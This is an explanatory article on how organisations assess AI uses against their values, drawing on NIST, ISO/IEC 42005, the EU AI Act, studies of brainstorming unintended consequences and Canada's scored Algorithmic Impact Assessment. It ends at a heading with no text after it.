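# Acceptable-use assessment for AI systems: how organisations judge uses and side effects against their values

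## What an acceptable-use assessment decides

In an acceptable-use assessment, an organisation decides whether a use of an artificial intelligence (AI) system and its likely consequences fit stated values, and under what conditions the use is acceptable. These include organisational values, which the organisation commits to in its policies, mission or contracts, and societal values, which are the wider public's standards as expressed in law, human rights and the views of affected people. Companies, charities and public bodies run such assessments under various names, and some governments require their own departments to do so. The developer that builds a system and the deployer that uses it in a particular setting may each assess it and reach different answers.

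In an invented example, a telephone company runs a call centre with 300 agents. It buys software that scores each recorded call out of 100, based on how often the agent interrupts, how fast the agent talks and how tense the agent's voice sounds. Team leaders use the scores to coach staff, and the company assesses and approves that use. Ten months later, it has to cut 30 jobs. The software hasn't changed, but managers need a quick ranking, so they sort the agents by average score and dismiss the bottom 30.

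Coaching was the intended use, meaning the purpose, users and setting for which the company approved the system. The dismissals were a foreseeable misuse, a use outside the intended one that a reasonable assessor would expect some people to try. Managers who have a number for every employee will sooner or later be tempted to rank employees by it. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC define the term more narrowly in the final draft of ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025), where misuse is reasonably foreseeable if it can result from "readily predictable behaviour of intended users". Team leaders are intended users of the coaching tool, but the human resources (HR) managers who draw up the dismissal list are not, so an assessor who applied that definition literally could miss them.

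An unintended consequence is an effect, good or bad, that nobody aimed at. It can arise even when everyone uses the system as planned. For example, agents might learn to speak in the slow, even voice that scores well, and so become worse at calming an angry caller. They might also interrupt people less, which would be a gain.

The dismissals are also a change of use after approval. The managers may have every right to decide who goes, but the approval they rely on covered only coaching. The score may be good enough for choosing which calls a team leader should listen to again, yet almost useless for measuring who does the work well. An agent who is wrongly scored would now lose their livelihood instead of spending twenty minutes in needless coaching.

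### From description to decision

The first step is to describe the use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers this step in *Map*, one of the four parts of its voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). NIST recommends that organisations write down the purpose, the expected users, the setting, the laws and norms that apply there, and whether the output will support a human decision or replace it. It also recommends that they record settings outside the intended use and ask whether a method without AI would do the job better. In the call centre, for example, a senior agent could listen to ten calls a month instead.

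The precision of the company's description matters a good deal. "Improving call quality with AI" would cover the dismissals about as well as the coaching, while "Team leaders see scores for their own team and pick up to three calls per agent for a coaching talk" would cover only the coaching.

The assessment next lists the people affected, including the agents, their team leaders and the callers, who never chose the software. ISO and IEC define an interested party as anyone who can affect a decision, be affected by it, or believe themselves affected. They mention labour representatives among the people who can contribute. NIST also recommends involving affected groups in setting priorities. The practical reason to involve them is that they know things the assessors may not. An agent on the complaints line, for example, could explain that her calls sound tense because the callers are furious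 before she picks up.

The assessor then lists the benefits and harms for each group. This is hard, and researchers have run experiments on how to do it better. The published version of the standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), gives eight headings: accountability, transparency, fairness and discrimination, privacy, reliability, safety, explainability and environmental impact. The result is an impact assessment, a documented study of how a system may benefit or harm people and society. It is often the main input to the decision on use, but it doesn't determine that decision, since two firms could agree on every line about the speech software and still disagree about whether to buy it.

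They would disagree because of the next step, the comparison with stated values. NIST suggests that an organisation check its concerns about the system's purpose against its own mission statements and AI principles, and also look for places where those principles differ from society's values. A call centre whose code of conduct has nothing on monitoring staff would easily pass the first check. NIST also suggests flagging latent incentives that may contribute to harm. If the call centre expects to reduce its staff within the year, it has such an incentive, and the assessor should know about it.

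Then the organisation chooses mitigations, which are measures that make a harm less likely or less severe. The call centre might delete scores after 90 days, or hide individual averages from anyone above team leader. A named person then has to accept or refuse the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after these measures.

The organisation may approve the use, approve it for as long as the mitigations hold, restrict it, or refuse it. A restriction might allow coaching for permanent staff but not for agents on probation. NIST recommends setting in advance a maximum level of risk above which the system will not go into service, and keeping the decision independent of anyone's financial or reputational stake in it. By that standard, the head of operations should not make the decision, because they have promised the board savings from the software. NIST also treats prohibitive difficulty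 in mapping the risks as a possible reason to refuse.

After the decision, someone records the reasons, so that a manager who asks months later why HR cannot open the scores can find the answer. Someone also sets review triggers, which are events or dates that require the organisation to assess the use again.

NIST is revising its framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House instructed the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. *Map* currently includes advice on demographic diversity in the assessing team, so some guidance on whose views and which values to consider may be removed.

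### Turning a value into a condition

Suppose the company promises "respect for staff" in its code of conduct. Nobody can check software against that phrase. NIST's example of a system requirement, "the system shall respect the privacy of its users", is only a little easier to test. To make the promise testable, the assessor has to ask what staff would complain about if the company broke it, and what evidence would settle the complaint.

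| What respect might mean here | Condition on the coaching tool | Evidence of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Scores do not decide anyone's job | Only the coaching team can open individual scores | An HR account in the monthly access log |
| The tool is fair to different speakers | Where human listeners rate calls as equal, average scores for native and non-native speakers differ by at most 3 points | A larger gap in a quarterly sample of 200 calls |
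| Agents can answer back | A person re-marks any disputed call within five working days | Older requests still open |
| Monitoring has limits | The software deletes scores after 90 days | Older scores in the database |

The call centre and these figures are invented. In a real call centre, somebody would have to choose the figures, and much of the argument about what respect means would probably be about the 3 points and the 90 days. The four conditions are also only stand-ins for respect, since an agent could still find it degrading to have a machine score her voice even if all four were met.

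A condition like this can be weighed against benefits, so a slightly larger gap between speakers might be tolerable for a while if the coaching helps new staff a lot. Other values work as fixed prohibitions that apply whatever the benefit. One that is directly relevant to the call centre is Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act, which bans systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* limit the ban to inferences from biometric data such as the voice. Under the guidelines, a system that concludes from an agent's voice that she is angry is recognising emotion, but one that only notes that she has raised her voice is not.

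The Commission bans these systems partly because their scientific basis is weak, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even one person does so differently at different times. Its other reason is that workers have less power than the people who monitor them. Both are reasons to distrust a decision made by weighing benefits against harms. If nobody can measure the benefit reliably, it is hard to weigh, and the employer who does the weighing also stands to gain. Outside work and education, emotion recognition is generally classed as high-risk rather than banned, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* makes the same point about call-centre customers, whose emotions a company may still monitor. The law could therefore forbid a company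 from analysing the employee's emotions on a recorded call but allow it, with safeguards, to analyse the customer's.

Someone must still interpret how fixed rules apply to borderline cases. According to HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*, the Commission's guidelines rule out using webcams and voice recognition to track the emotions of call-centre employees, but allow such tools for personal training if the results do not go to HR. Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025) adds that the results must not affect assessment, promotion or the work relationship in any other way. It also notes that the Act itself does not contain this exemption. If the invented company were in Europe, its permission for coaching would therefore have been somewhat uncertain, and it would have had no permission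 for the dismissals.

Weighing interests case by case can lead to the same result as a prohibition. In 2022, before the Act existed, the Hungarian data protection authority considered a bank's analysis of emotion in recorded voices. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the authority called for a separate balancing of interests for employees, because of their subordinate position, and told the bank to stop analysing emotions. A prohibition has the advantage that the same case doesn't have to be argued again at every company.

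### Values as conditions for adoption

There is some evidence that charities and international bodies treat their own values as limits on AI use even when no law forces them to. *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations* (Ali, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 15 AI experts and technology leaders, held between March and May 2025. Eleven worked for environmental organisations, three for humanitarian ones and one in development. When a use of AI seemed to threaten sustainability, neutrality or the trust of the communities they served, interviewees described that as a question of whether to adopt it, or under what conditions, more than as a drawback to weigh against efficiency.

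One organisation's head of digital transformation avoided AI for recruitment and for managing personal data because of concerns about bias and privacy. Another interviewee rejected ChatGPT because it was not open source, and declined to use AI-supported decisions when the model's output lacked an explanation. A third preferred Microsoft's Copilot because the organisation's data stayed inside its own document system. Ali and colleagues recommend that, before deployment, such organisations sort proposed uses into those that should proceed, those that need safeguards such as human oversight, and those to exclude.

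Interviewees in the study also cared about the environmental impact of AI, but two of them said they lacked the figures on energy use and emissions they needed to check a vendor's claims. A commitment to sustainability is hard to apply as a condition of purchase when the buyer can't tell whether a product meets it.

This evidence is modest because the researchers found their interviewees through a network of organisations they already work with, most of the sample came from large international groups in the Global North, and the interviews record only what people say they decided. Some organisations also didn't adopt AI because of tight budgets and messy data, and from outside this can look much like a decision made on principle. Still, the refusals are concrete enough to show that at least a few organisations use values this way.

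### Policies, capability tests and the organisation's own risks

Several other documents resemble an acceptable-use assessment but serve different purposes. An acceptable-use policy, which some companies call a usage policy, is the set of published or contractual rules on what users may and may not do with a system. The vendor of the speech software might have one that forbids customers to base dismissals on scores. The vendor would have written that rule for all its customers, before it knew of this call centre, whereas an assessment covers one use in one place. A clear ban in the vendor's contract would settle the question of dismissals without any weighing, and several assessments with the same result might lead a company to write a new rule.

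A capability test measures how well a model performs. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a current example, a NIST service that uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reports that NIST also released a draft method in August 2026 for organisations to build their own evaluations. An assessor needs results like these, since software that mishears a regional accent will treat some agents unfairly. But a better score doesn't make a use acceptable. The speech software would arguably be more intrusive if it measured tension in a voice perfectly.

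The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), a US bank supervisor, makes a similar distinction in its examiners' framework for "Super Intelligence", the US government's new official name for AI. The framework starts from a system's defined purpose and permitted use, and lets banks classify risk by possible consequences rather than technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent with authority to start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

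The same framework illustrates the last related type of assessment, a risk assessment of the organisation's own losses. The OCC tells examiners to look at what AI adds to the risks a bank already manages, such as operational, compliance and credit risk, rather than treat it as a separate category. A call centre that worked this way would list unfair-dismissal claims, fines for mishandled data and the chance that the vendor goes bankrupt. It would count the dismissed agent's loss only as a possible lawsuit, so her loss would get very little weight if she were unlikely to sue. An impact assessment would give it the same weight however likely she was to sue.

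techUK, a British technology trade association, separates the two differently: impact assessments identify foreseeable impacts, and risk assessments set strategies for mitigation. That seems too clean, given that ISO/IEC 42005 has its own clause on measures to address harms. Whose losses count is the more useful test.

### Documentation and reassessment under ISO/IEC 42005

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42005 in May 2025 as guidance for organisations of any size that develop, provide or use AI systems. It requires no certification, as the law firm CMS points out in *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*. Its companion, ISO/IEC 42001, covers the AI management system, which is the set of policies, roles and reviews through which an organisation runs its AI work. An annex to ISO/IEC 42005 maps the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 to the steps of an impact assessment, so that each assessment becomes part of that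 system. In the introduction to ISO/IEC 42005, ISO and IEC describe a governing body that uses its understanding of impacts to keep AI systems in line with "company values and goals". They leave the choice of values to the organisation and the law.

The documentation first describes what the system does, its purpose, its intended uses and, under a separate heading, its unintended uses. It then covers the data, the algorithms and models, and where the system is deployed, including the languages used there. The organisation lists the interested parties, the benefits and harms to them, and the measures it will take. It also considers system failure separately from reasonably foreseeable misuse. That separation would have helped the call centre. The software worked as designed in the dismissals, so an assessor who looked only for malfunctions, such as a wrong score caused by a bad telephone line,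 would have found nothing to report.

Not every system needs a full assessment. ISO/IEC suggest that an organisation may first run a shorter assessment to find out whether a system is high-risk, provided it writes down what it means by high-risk. The organisation should also set thresholds for sensitive uses, which can have a significant adverse impact on people or societies, and for restricted uses, which laws, policies or contracts constrain. CMS adds that the approval procedure should specify who signs off and when the organisation needs external validation.

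Under the final draft, an organisation "should consider" a new assessment when any of a long list of things changes, including the intended use or users, customers' expectations, the data, the system's performance, the operating environment, and laws, contracts or internal policies. The new assessment should come before the organisation makes the change. CMS describes reassessment in these cases as required, which is stronger than the draft's wording.

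The dismissals would have met the first item on that list on two counts, since both the purpose and the users were new. But people might not have noticed. The managers who wanted a ranking were sorting a spreadsheet and had no reason to think they were changing the intended use of an AI system. A trigger is more likely to work if it is part of a step people must take to make the change. If HR can get the scores only by asking the person who signed the original approval, the request itself starts the review.

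## Experiments on foreseeing unintended consequences

An assessor can weigh only the side effects that somebody has thought of. At the invented call centre, someone had to realise that agents might adopt a flat voice to please the software before anyone could decide whether that mattered. Researchers have found in small experiments that structured exercises, stories and lists drafted by AI all lead people to name more consequences, or more kinds of them. But the experiments stop before any system goes into service, so they can't show how many of the real consequences a team would have foreseen.

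### Ways of making the list

The simplest method is for a group to work through a set of questions together. In consequence scanning, a workshop format from the British think tank Doteveryone, a team asks what intended and unintended consequences a product might have, which to encourage and which to mitigate.

British civil servants wrote a more detailed set of questions while building Assist, a generative AI tool for government communicators. They published it in Government Communications' *The Mitigating 'Hidden' AI Risks Toolkit* (2025). The questions fall under six headings: poor-quality output, use for the wrong tasks, emotional reactions, changes to workflow, ethics, and the loss of human contact. One workflow question is whether the tool could take over the easy tasks and leave staff with only the demanding ones. A mixed group, which for Assist included data scientists, behavioural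 scientists and HR specialists, writes down every risk it can think of, however unlikely, then ranks them by likelihood and severity.

The Assist team also read anonymised samples of what early users had typed and asked how each use could go wrong. It came up with more than 100 hypothetical risks and cut them to 33 priorities. Each team member watches one category, and the team meets for 45 minutes every fortnight to discuss what they have noticed. The team has demoted some risks that didn't materialise and added new ones.

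A team can also start with the people a system will affect. *AI Sustainability in Practice Part Two* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a workbook for civil servants, advises teams to assess the impact on these people during design, again once the model is trained and tested, and repeatedly after launch. To find people it has overlooked, a team can ask each group it has identified who else is affected, until no new names come up. For example, a call-centre agent might name the callers, and a caller might name the elderly father she is calling on behalf of. In empathy mapping, the team picks one affected person and writes down what that person sees, hears, says, does, thinks and feels.

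In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026), researchers had a language model write scenarios about generative AI in the news. Each scenario was a short story with a time and place, characters with motives, and a plot. The researchers instructed the model not to propose solutions or let the characters reflect on what had happened, which left the reflection to the reader.

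The Futures Wheel lets a team follow a chain of events without writing a story. The team puts widespread use of the system at the centre of a board, asks what would happen next, and writes the answers in a ring around it. It then asks the same question about each answer to fill a second ring, and again for a third. In the call centre, scoring might lead agents to speak more slowly, which would make calls longer, which would make other callers wait.

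A language model can also draft the list. Usually, someone describes the system and asks the model for risks. Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, describe a more elaborate method. They start with a few roles, such as developer, user and regulator, and have a model suggest further roles from the viewpoint of each. The model then plays all of them, and each simulated person proposes risks and passes them on to others in a network. For a companion chatbot, the simulated product manager raised incompatibility with existing infrastructure, and the simulated parent raised an unhealthy reliance on the chatbot that would hold back a user's social development. Zhou and colleagues intend such lists as a starting point for real people, and warn against giving them to regulators as a substitute for evidence from stakeholders.

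### Brainstorming with and without AI

In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) compared teams with and without AI help. They ran ten workshops with 54 people in Cambridge, Oxford and London in June and July 2025. The participants were company employees, researchers and students. All of them had degrees, and they had signed up individually rather than as existing teams.

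Six teams assessed a companion chatbot, three with AI help and three without. In each group of three, one team used the Futures Wheel, one used empathy mapping and one had a blank board. The two structured methods did clearly better than the blank board, so the four teams that assessed a system for allocating kidney transplants used only those methods. Every team listed benefits and risks, grouped them and proposed mitigations.

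The AI tool ran on GPT-4.1 and appeared beside a shared online whiteboard. When asked, it gave hints, refined ideas, grouped notes and showed real incidents. An earlier version posted its own ideas every five to seven minutes, which people in the design workshops found intrusive and patronising. After the workshops, five raters who worked in law or AI engineering scored every idea on qualities such as plausibility, severity and novelty.

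| Ideas listed | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without AI | Kidney system, with AI | Kidney system, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 68 | 29 | 33 | 27 |
| Risks | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Mitigations | 78 | 54 | 59 | 29 |
| Total | 242 | 163 | 138 | 98 |

With AI help, the chatbot teams listed 48% more ideas. Govers and colleagues report a 22% gain for the kidney system, although their own counts give 41%. But many of the extra ideas were not risks. The number of risks rose by 20% for the chatbot and by about 10% for the kidney system, where most of the extra ideas were mitigations.

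The raters judged the AI-assisted teams' risks for the chatbot to be more plausible (3.86 against 3.56 out of 5) and more severe (3.56 against 3.30), but no more novel. For the kidney system, the AI-assisted teams' risks were more specific to that use, but the raters saw no clear difference in plausibility, severity or novelty.

Fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from the AI. Teams mostly turned to it when they were stuck or short of time, and one participant said that people became less critical of its output under time pressure. People tended to think of societal and long-term risks, while the AI mostly suggested risks related to what the model could or couldn't do. Govers and colleagues conclude that people should come up with their own ideas first, and that AI should do more later, when the team sorts and refines them.

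The chatbot teams with AI help were also more confident afterwards about assessing risks (3.80 against 3.03 out of 5) and more comfortable using the chatbot or recommending it to a friend (2.74 against 1.97). Govers and colleagues count both as improvements, but the second seems more worrying because every team assessed the same chatbot. If help with the list makes assessors view the product more favourably, an organisation should probably not leave the decision on use to the people who made the list.

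Since only one team worked under each combination of conditions, a single talkative or well-informed member could explain a difference. The statistical tests compare hundreds of ideas, but those ideas came from only ten teams. The researchers also didn't select participants or raters for medical knowledge, so the weaker result for the kidney system may be due as much to them as to the AI. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, and a current one might be more useful on a specialised subject.

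### Starting lists and stories

Zhou and colleagues tested whether a starting list of risks drafted by AI helps people think further. They divided 40 young chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, into 11 teams. Five teams received risks that AI practitioners had brainstormed for a companion chatbot, and the other six received the same number of risks from the simulated network. All the teams then filled in a Futures Wheel.

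The teams with the AI-drafted list named 21.1 risks on average, and the other teams named 15.6. Both groups averaged 5.2 immediate consequences, so the whole difference came from less direct ones. Teams with the list averaged 8.7 consequences in the second ring and 7.2 in the third, while the others averaged 5.2 in each. Teams with the list also named more than twice as many socioeconomic and environmental harms, but slightly fewer privacy and security risks.

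This result is surprising given the other experiment, in which the risks the AI suggested were mostly about the model. One possible reason is that Zhou and colleagues simulated parents, clinicians and policymakers instead of asking one assistant for ideas. Another difference is that people thought of the extra consequences themselves, using the list only as a prompt. The researchers counted and classified these consequences but didn't rate them, so some of the distant ones may be far-fetched. Every team had a list of some kind, so the experiment doesn't show whether having one is better than having none.

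Stories seem to widen the range of harms people consider. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 45 people to describe the possible benefits and harms of consumer health systems. One group did so directly, another first read short stories about benefits and harms, and a third discussed such stories with simulated experts. A language model produced each story by simulating an encounter between people and the system step by step, then condensing it into five sentences.

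The researchers sorted the harms into 17 types. In the group without stories, 79.1% of the harms fell into three types: reduced health or well-being, loss of a service or benefit, and violations of privacy. The researchers measured the spread with Shannon entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of harms of type i. Entropy is zero if everyone names the same type, and about 4.09 if all 17 are equally common. It was 2.33 without stories, 2.93 after reading and 3.70 after discussion, equivalent to about 5, 8 and 13 equally common types.

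A wider spread of harms isn't necessarily a better forecast. Someone who has just read about software that misreads a patient's culture may name cultural harm only because the story mentioned it. The two people who sorted the harms also agreed only moderately on the types (a kappa of 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement), and the measure of spread depends on their sorting. Most participants had technical backgrounds, so the result may not carry over to patients or clinicians. Still, a story is easy to try, and a team that has listed almost only privacy risks has good reason to try one.

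### Scoring without a complete list

None of these researchers could calculate what share of the consequences a team had found, because nobody has a complete list. Smith, Deng and colleagues (2025) drew on more than 100 sources and a brainstorming session with 18 experts for *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook*, but they warn that their questions are incomplete. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), researchers built a classification of AI harms from Reddit comments. They caution that Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, so harms to other people are probably underrepresented.

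Researchers therefore use counts, ratings or interviews instead. In the study of *BLIP* (2024), a catalogue of undesirable consequences of technology, participants first listed the consequences they already knew of, and two researchers counted the distinct ones. A count is easy to understand, but a team can raise it by splitting one worry into three. Ratings are also flawed, because a familiar risk will tend to score well for plausibility and a bizarre one for novelty. Zhou and colleagues also rated only those AI-drafted risks that matched something a practitioner had listed, which would leave out the ones no practitioner had thought of. Interviews, such as the 20 with computer science researchers in *That's important, but* (2023), can show whether and how people try to anticipate consequences, but not how many they miss.

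A more direct test would be to save the list and compare it with what happens after launch. The Assist team does this informally when it demotes risks that haven't appeared. Even then, a correct prediction would look like a false alarm if a mitigation had prevented the harm.

A method from software inspection can roughly estimate how many consequences have been missed. Two reviewers independently search the same program for defects, and the overlap between their lists is used to estimate how many defects both missed. Suppose that two teams at the call centre separately list the consequences of the coaching software. The first lists 20, the second lists 15, and 6 appear on both lists (these numbers are invented).

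The first team found 6 of the second team's 15 consequences, or 40%. If the second team's list is a fair sample of all the consequences, the first team found about 40% of the total. Its list has 20, so the total would be about 50. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap, here 20 × 15 / 6. Together the teams found 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 different consequences, so about 21 would still be missing.

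The estimate is usually too low when the teams share blind spots. Suppose there are 80 consequences, and 30 of them would occur only to somebody who has worked the night shift. If neither team includes such a person, both can find only the other 50, and the formula will give an estimate of about 50 however carefully they work. Obvious consequences also lower the estimate, because both teams list them. If the overlap were 10 instead of 6, the estimate would fall to 30, and the 25 consequences found would seem to be nearly all of them.

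The estimate can also be too high. A team of lawyers and a team of engineers may look for such different things that their lists hardly overlap. Consequences are also harder to match than defects in a program, which are fairly distinct, because consequences can be divided almost without limit. Somebody must decide whether "agents feel watched" and "agents are more stressed" are the same consequence, and one match fewer would raise the estimate from 50 to 60.

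Using a language model as the second team wouldn't remove the shared blind spots, because the model learned from what people have written. Zhou and colleagues checked more than 1,000 possible pairs by hand and found a counterpart in the AI-drafted lists for 108 of the practitioners' 244 risks, or 44%. The model therefore misses many risks that people think of, but the figure doesn't show what both missed. The estimate that about 21 consequences may be missing is more useful as a warning than as a measurement, because it gives an assessor a reason to ask a night-shift agent before signing anything.

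### Effects that build up over time

Some consequences are hard to list in advance because no single output causes them. Government Communications illustrate this with two thought experiments. In the first, an organisation uses AI to automate all the easy tasks of an employee called Marco. Writing emails and entering data had given him a rest between harder jobs, and without them he becomes tired and less productive. His managers don't connect this with the AI, so they automate more. In the second, a hiring manager checks an AI's scores for job applicants, finds each one plausible and changes none. That may do little harm once, but if every manager does it, a bias in the scores can become part of how the organisation recruits.

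Testing the software alone would reveal no problem in Marco's case. Even tests with users can miss a side effect. OpenAI ran such tests before releasing a GPT-4o update, but they missed a side effect, and the company later withdrew the update.

Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2027), in *CIRCLE*, a paper for a 2026 conference, propose a way to study such effects. They distinguish a system's immediate outputs from secondary effects, such as changes in workflow or job roles, and from tertiary effects, such as changes in productivity over a longer period. Their example is a classroom chatbot, and the method has six stages:

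1. School leaders, teachers and the community say what worries them. Here it is over-reliance, which the evaluators define as teachers and students deferring their own judgments to the chatbot.
2. The evaluators decide what behaviour would show this and design tasks that could bring it out.
3. Teachers from different schools, with different levels of experience, use the chatbot in realistic trials. The evaluators can also recruit people who don't use AI, since the effects may reach them too.
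4. The evaluators analyse signs of over-reliance, such as how often a teacher checks an AI-written quiz against the required learning outcomes, together with quiz results and chat transcripts.
5. They discuss the findings with the people who raised the concern.
6. Staff keep monitoring after the school adopts the chatbot, and a change in how people use it can send the evaluators back to the first stage.

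Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026) work out the first stage in detail in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*. Context specification turns people's loosely expressed concerns into defined things an evaluator can observe. Their example is a publicly owned rail operator that wants AI to rank job applicants. Managers ask whether the tool saves time or creates rework, whether employees will lose critical skills, and whether liability will shift to frontline workers.

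The evaluators then describe how each effect could come about. Recruiters short of time might trust the top of the ranking, for instance, or read the chatbot's summary first and let it influence how they read the application. From this, the evaluators work out what evidence they need, such as how often recruiters overrule the ranking, in which direction, and whether they read the summary or the application first. They record the results in a context brief, along with what remains uncertain and which questions require observing people at work instead of running a test on a computer.

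Neither paper reports a trial, so it is unclear whether either method would reveal effects that a good workshop would miss. The classroom is an illustration, and Holmes and colleagues say their rail operator is hypothetical and call for work in real deployments. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that their method is slower and more expensive than automated testing, and that many teams may not be able to sustain it alone. Context specification relies on process maps, policies and incident logs, which organisations often keep badly.

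Timing would be another difficulty. To find out whether recruiters are losing the ability to judge an application, the rail operator would need to measure that ability before the tool arrives. If it waited until a year later, it would have nothing to compare the results with.

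## Canada's scored questionnaire for automated government decisions

Canadian federal departments use a scored questionnaire for much of the assessment. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it lets software make or influence a decision about somebody. The questions are fixed, and the answers earn points. The total puts the system in one of four impact levels, each with its own requirements, such as telling applicants about the software or leaving the final decision to a person.

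The points determine the conditions of use but never lead to a refusal. Even a system at the highest level may go ahead if the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers, approves it. Whether to automate a decision at all still depends on the law and the people in charge.

### Which systems must go through it

The government launched the directive in March 2019 and applies it to systems developed or bought after 1 April 2020. About 97 institutions must comply, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt under its own statute. The legal definition of a department includes National Defence but not the Canadian Armed Forces. National security systems are exempt, but the government encourages their owners to follow as many of the rules as secrecy allows.

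A system is in scope if it makes or supports an administrative decision, meaning one that can affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. It doesn't have to be AI, and it is in scope even if a human makes the final decision. The scope includes tools that rank job applicants, estimate the chance of fraud or summarise a file for the officer who will rule on it. It excludes spam filters and programs that turn away everyone under 18 because a regulation sets that age. Pilot projects are in scope once their output affects real people.

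The start date leaves a gap for older tools, though. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes Chinook, which the immigration department has used since 2018 to condense visa applications for its officers. The department maintains that Chinook is based on Microsoft Excel, isn't AI and makes no decisions. None of those points would exempt a new tool of the same kind. But Chinook is older than the rule, so under the guide's wording it would come into scope only if the department significantly modified it.

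### From answers to a level

The October 2025 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Main topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Reasons for automating, who the clients are, legal authority |
| System | 9 | 17 | Capabilities, developer, who is accountable |
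| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Whether it can explain its outputs, whether it keeps learning |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | The kind of decision |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Rights, health, income, environment, how reversible the effects are |
| Data | 16 | 55 | Personal information, security classification, bias |
| **All risk** | **65** | **169** | |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 | Who was consulted, when, and what they objected to |
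| Other measures | 37 | 65 | Data quality, procedural fairness, privacy |
| **All mitigation** | **41** | **75** | |

The points from the six risk areas add up to the raw impact score. If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it deducts 15% from the raw score. Otherwise, the raw score stands. The result, as a percentage of the maximum risk score, determines the impact level: up to 25% is Level I (little or no impact), 26% to 50% is Level II (moderate), 51% to 75% is Level III (high), and above 75% is Level IV (very high).

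The current score equals the raw score when the mitigation score is below 60 (80% of 75), and 0.85 times the raw score when the mitigation score is 60 or more.

In an invented example, a department wants software to recommend which applicants to refuse a home-heating grant. The questionnaire assigns 14 risk points for the project, 10 for the system, 9 for the algorithm, 5 for the decision, 30 for the impact and 30 for the data. The total is 98 out of 169, or 58%, which is Level III.

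With 59 mitigation points, the department is just short of the threshold and the system stays at Level III. With 60 it qualifies, and the score becomes 98 × 0.85 = 83.3 points, or 49%. The system is now at Level II. (The 15% comes off the system's own points. Taking 15 percentage points off the 58% would give 43%, which is a different calculation, though it leads to the same level here.)

The 15% deduction lowers a system's level only if its raw score is a little above a cut-off. Since 50 / 0.85 is 58.8, a Level III system with a raw score over about 59% can't reach Level II, however good its mitigations are. A Level IV system can drop to Level III only if its raw score is about 88% or lower.

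### What each level requires

These were the main duties just before the government amended the directive in June 2025. In the current tool, the type of peer review and the extent of human involvement still depend on the level.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least two experts | At least two experts |
| Notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice, plus published documentation about the system | As Level III |
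| Final decision | The system may decide alone | The system may decide alone | A person | A person |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with a check that staff completed them |
| Approval to operate | None | None | The department's deputy head | Treasury Board |

At Levels II to IV, a department can publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts. At every level, it must give people an explanation. A published account of common results is enough for the least serious systems, but for serious ones the department must explain each refusal to the person concerned. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists other duties that are the same at every level, including testing the data and the model for accuracy and bias before launch.

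Once the heating-grant software drops to Level II, it no longer needs the second expert, the published documentation, the staff courses or the deputy head's approval. Most importantly, a person no longer has to make the final decision, so the software could issue refusals instead of only recommending them. Applicants would still get a notice and could still challenge the result.

The deduction makes sense as a reward for testing data and setting up an appeals process, because both make harm less likely. But the reward is being allowed to drop other safeguards, which may protect against different harms. For example, the sixtieth point might come from better de-identification of personal data, which does not help a family that the software wrongly refuses.

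### What adding up the points can hide

Because the questionnaire adds up its scores, a low score in one area can offset a high score in another. The decision and impact areas together are worth 60 of the 169 risk points, and the data area alone is worth more than all the questions about effects on people. A system with the worst possible answers in the decision and impact areas and no points anywhere else would score 36%, which is Level II. No real system would score zero in the other four areas, but this system would need 27 points from them to reach Level III. A crude set of rules that uses a few pieces of non-sensitive data to cut off people's income might not score that many.

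The Secretariat also tells departments that don't know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but it can understate risk. A department that doesn't know how hard its decisions are to reverse would presumably record them as easy to reverse. Departments complete the questionnaire again before launch, when they should know more, but some effects appear only once a system is in use.

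Consultation now accounts for 10 of the 75 mitigation points in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, up from 2 of 46 in the earlier version. A department that consulted nobody could still earn the deduction, because the other measures are worth 65 points and the threshold is 60.

### A published assessment: employment insurance

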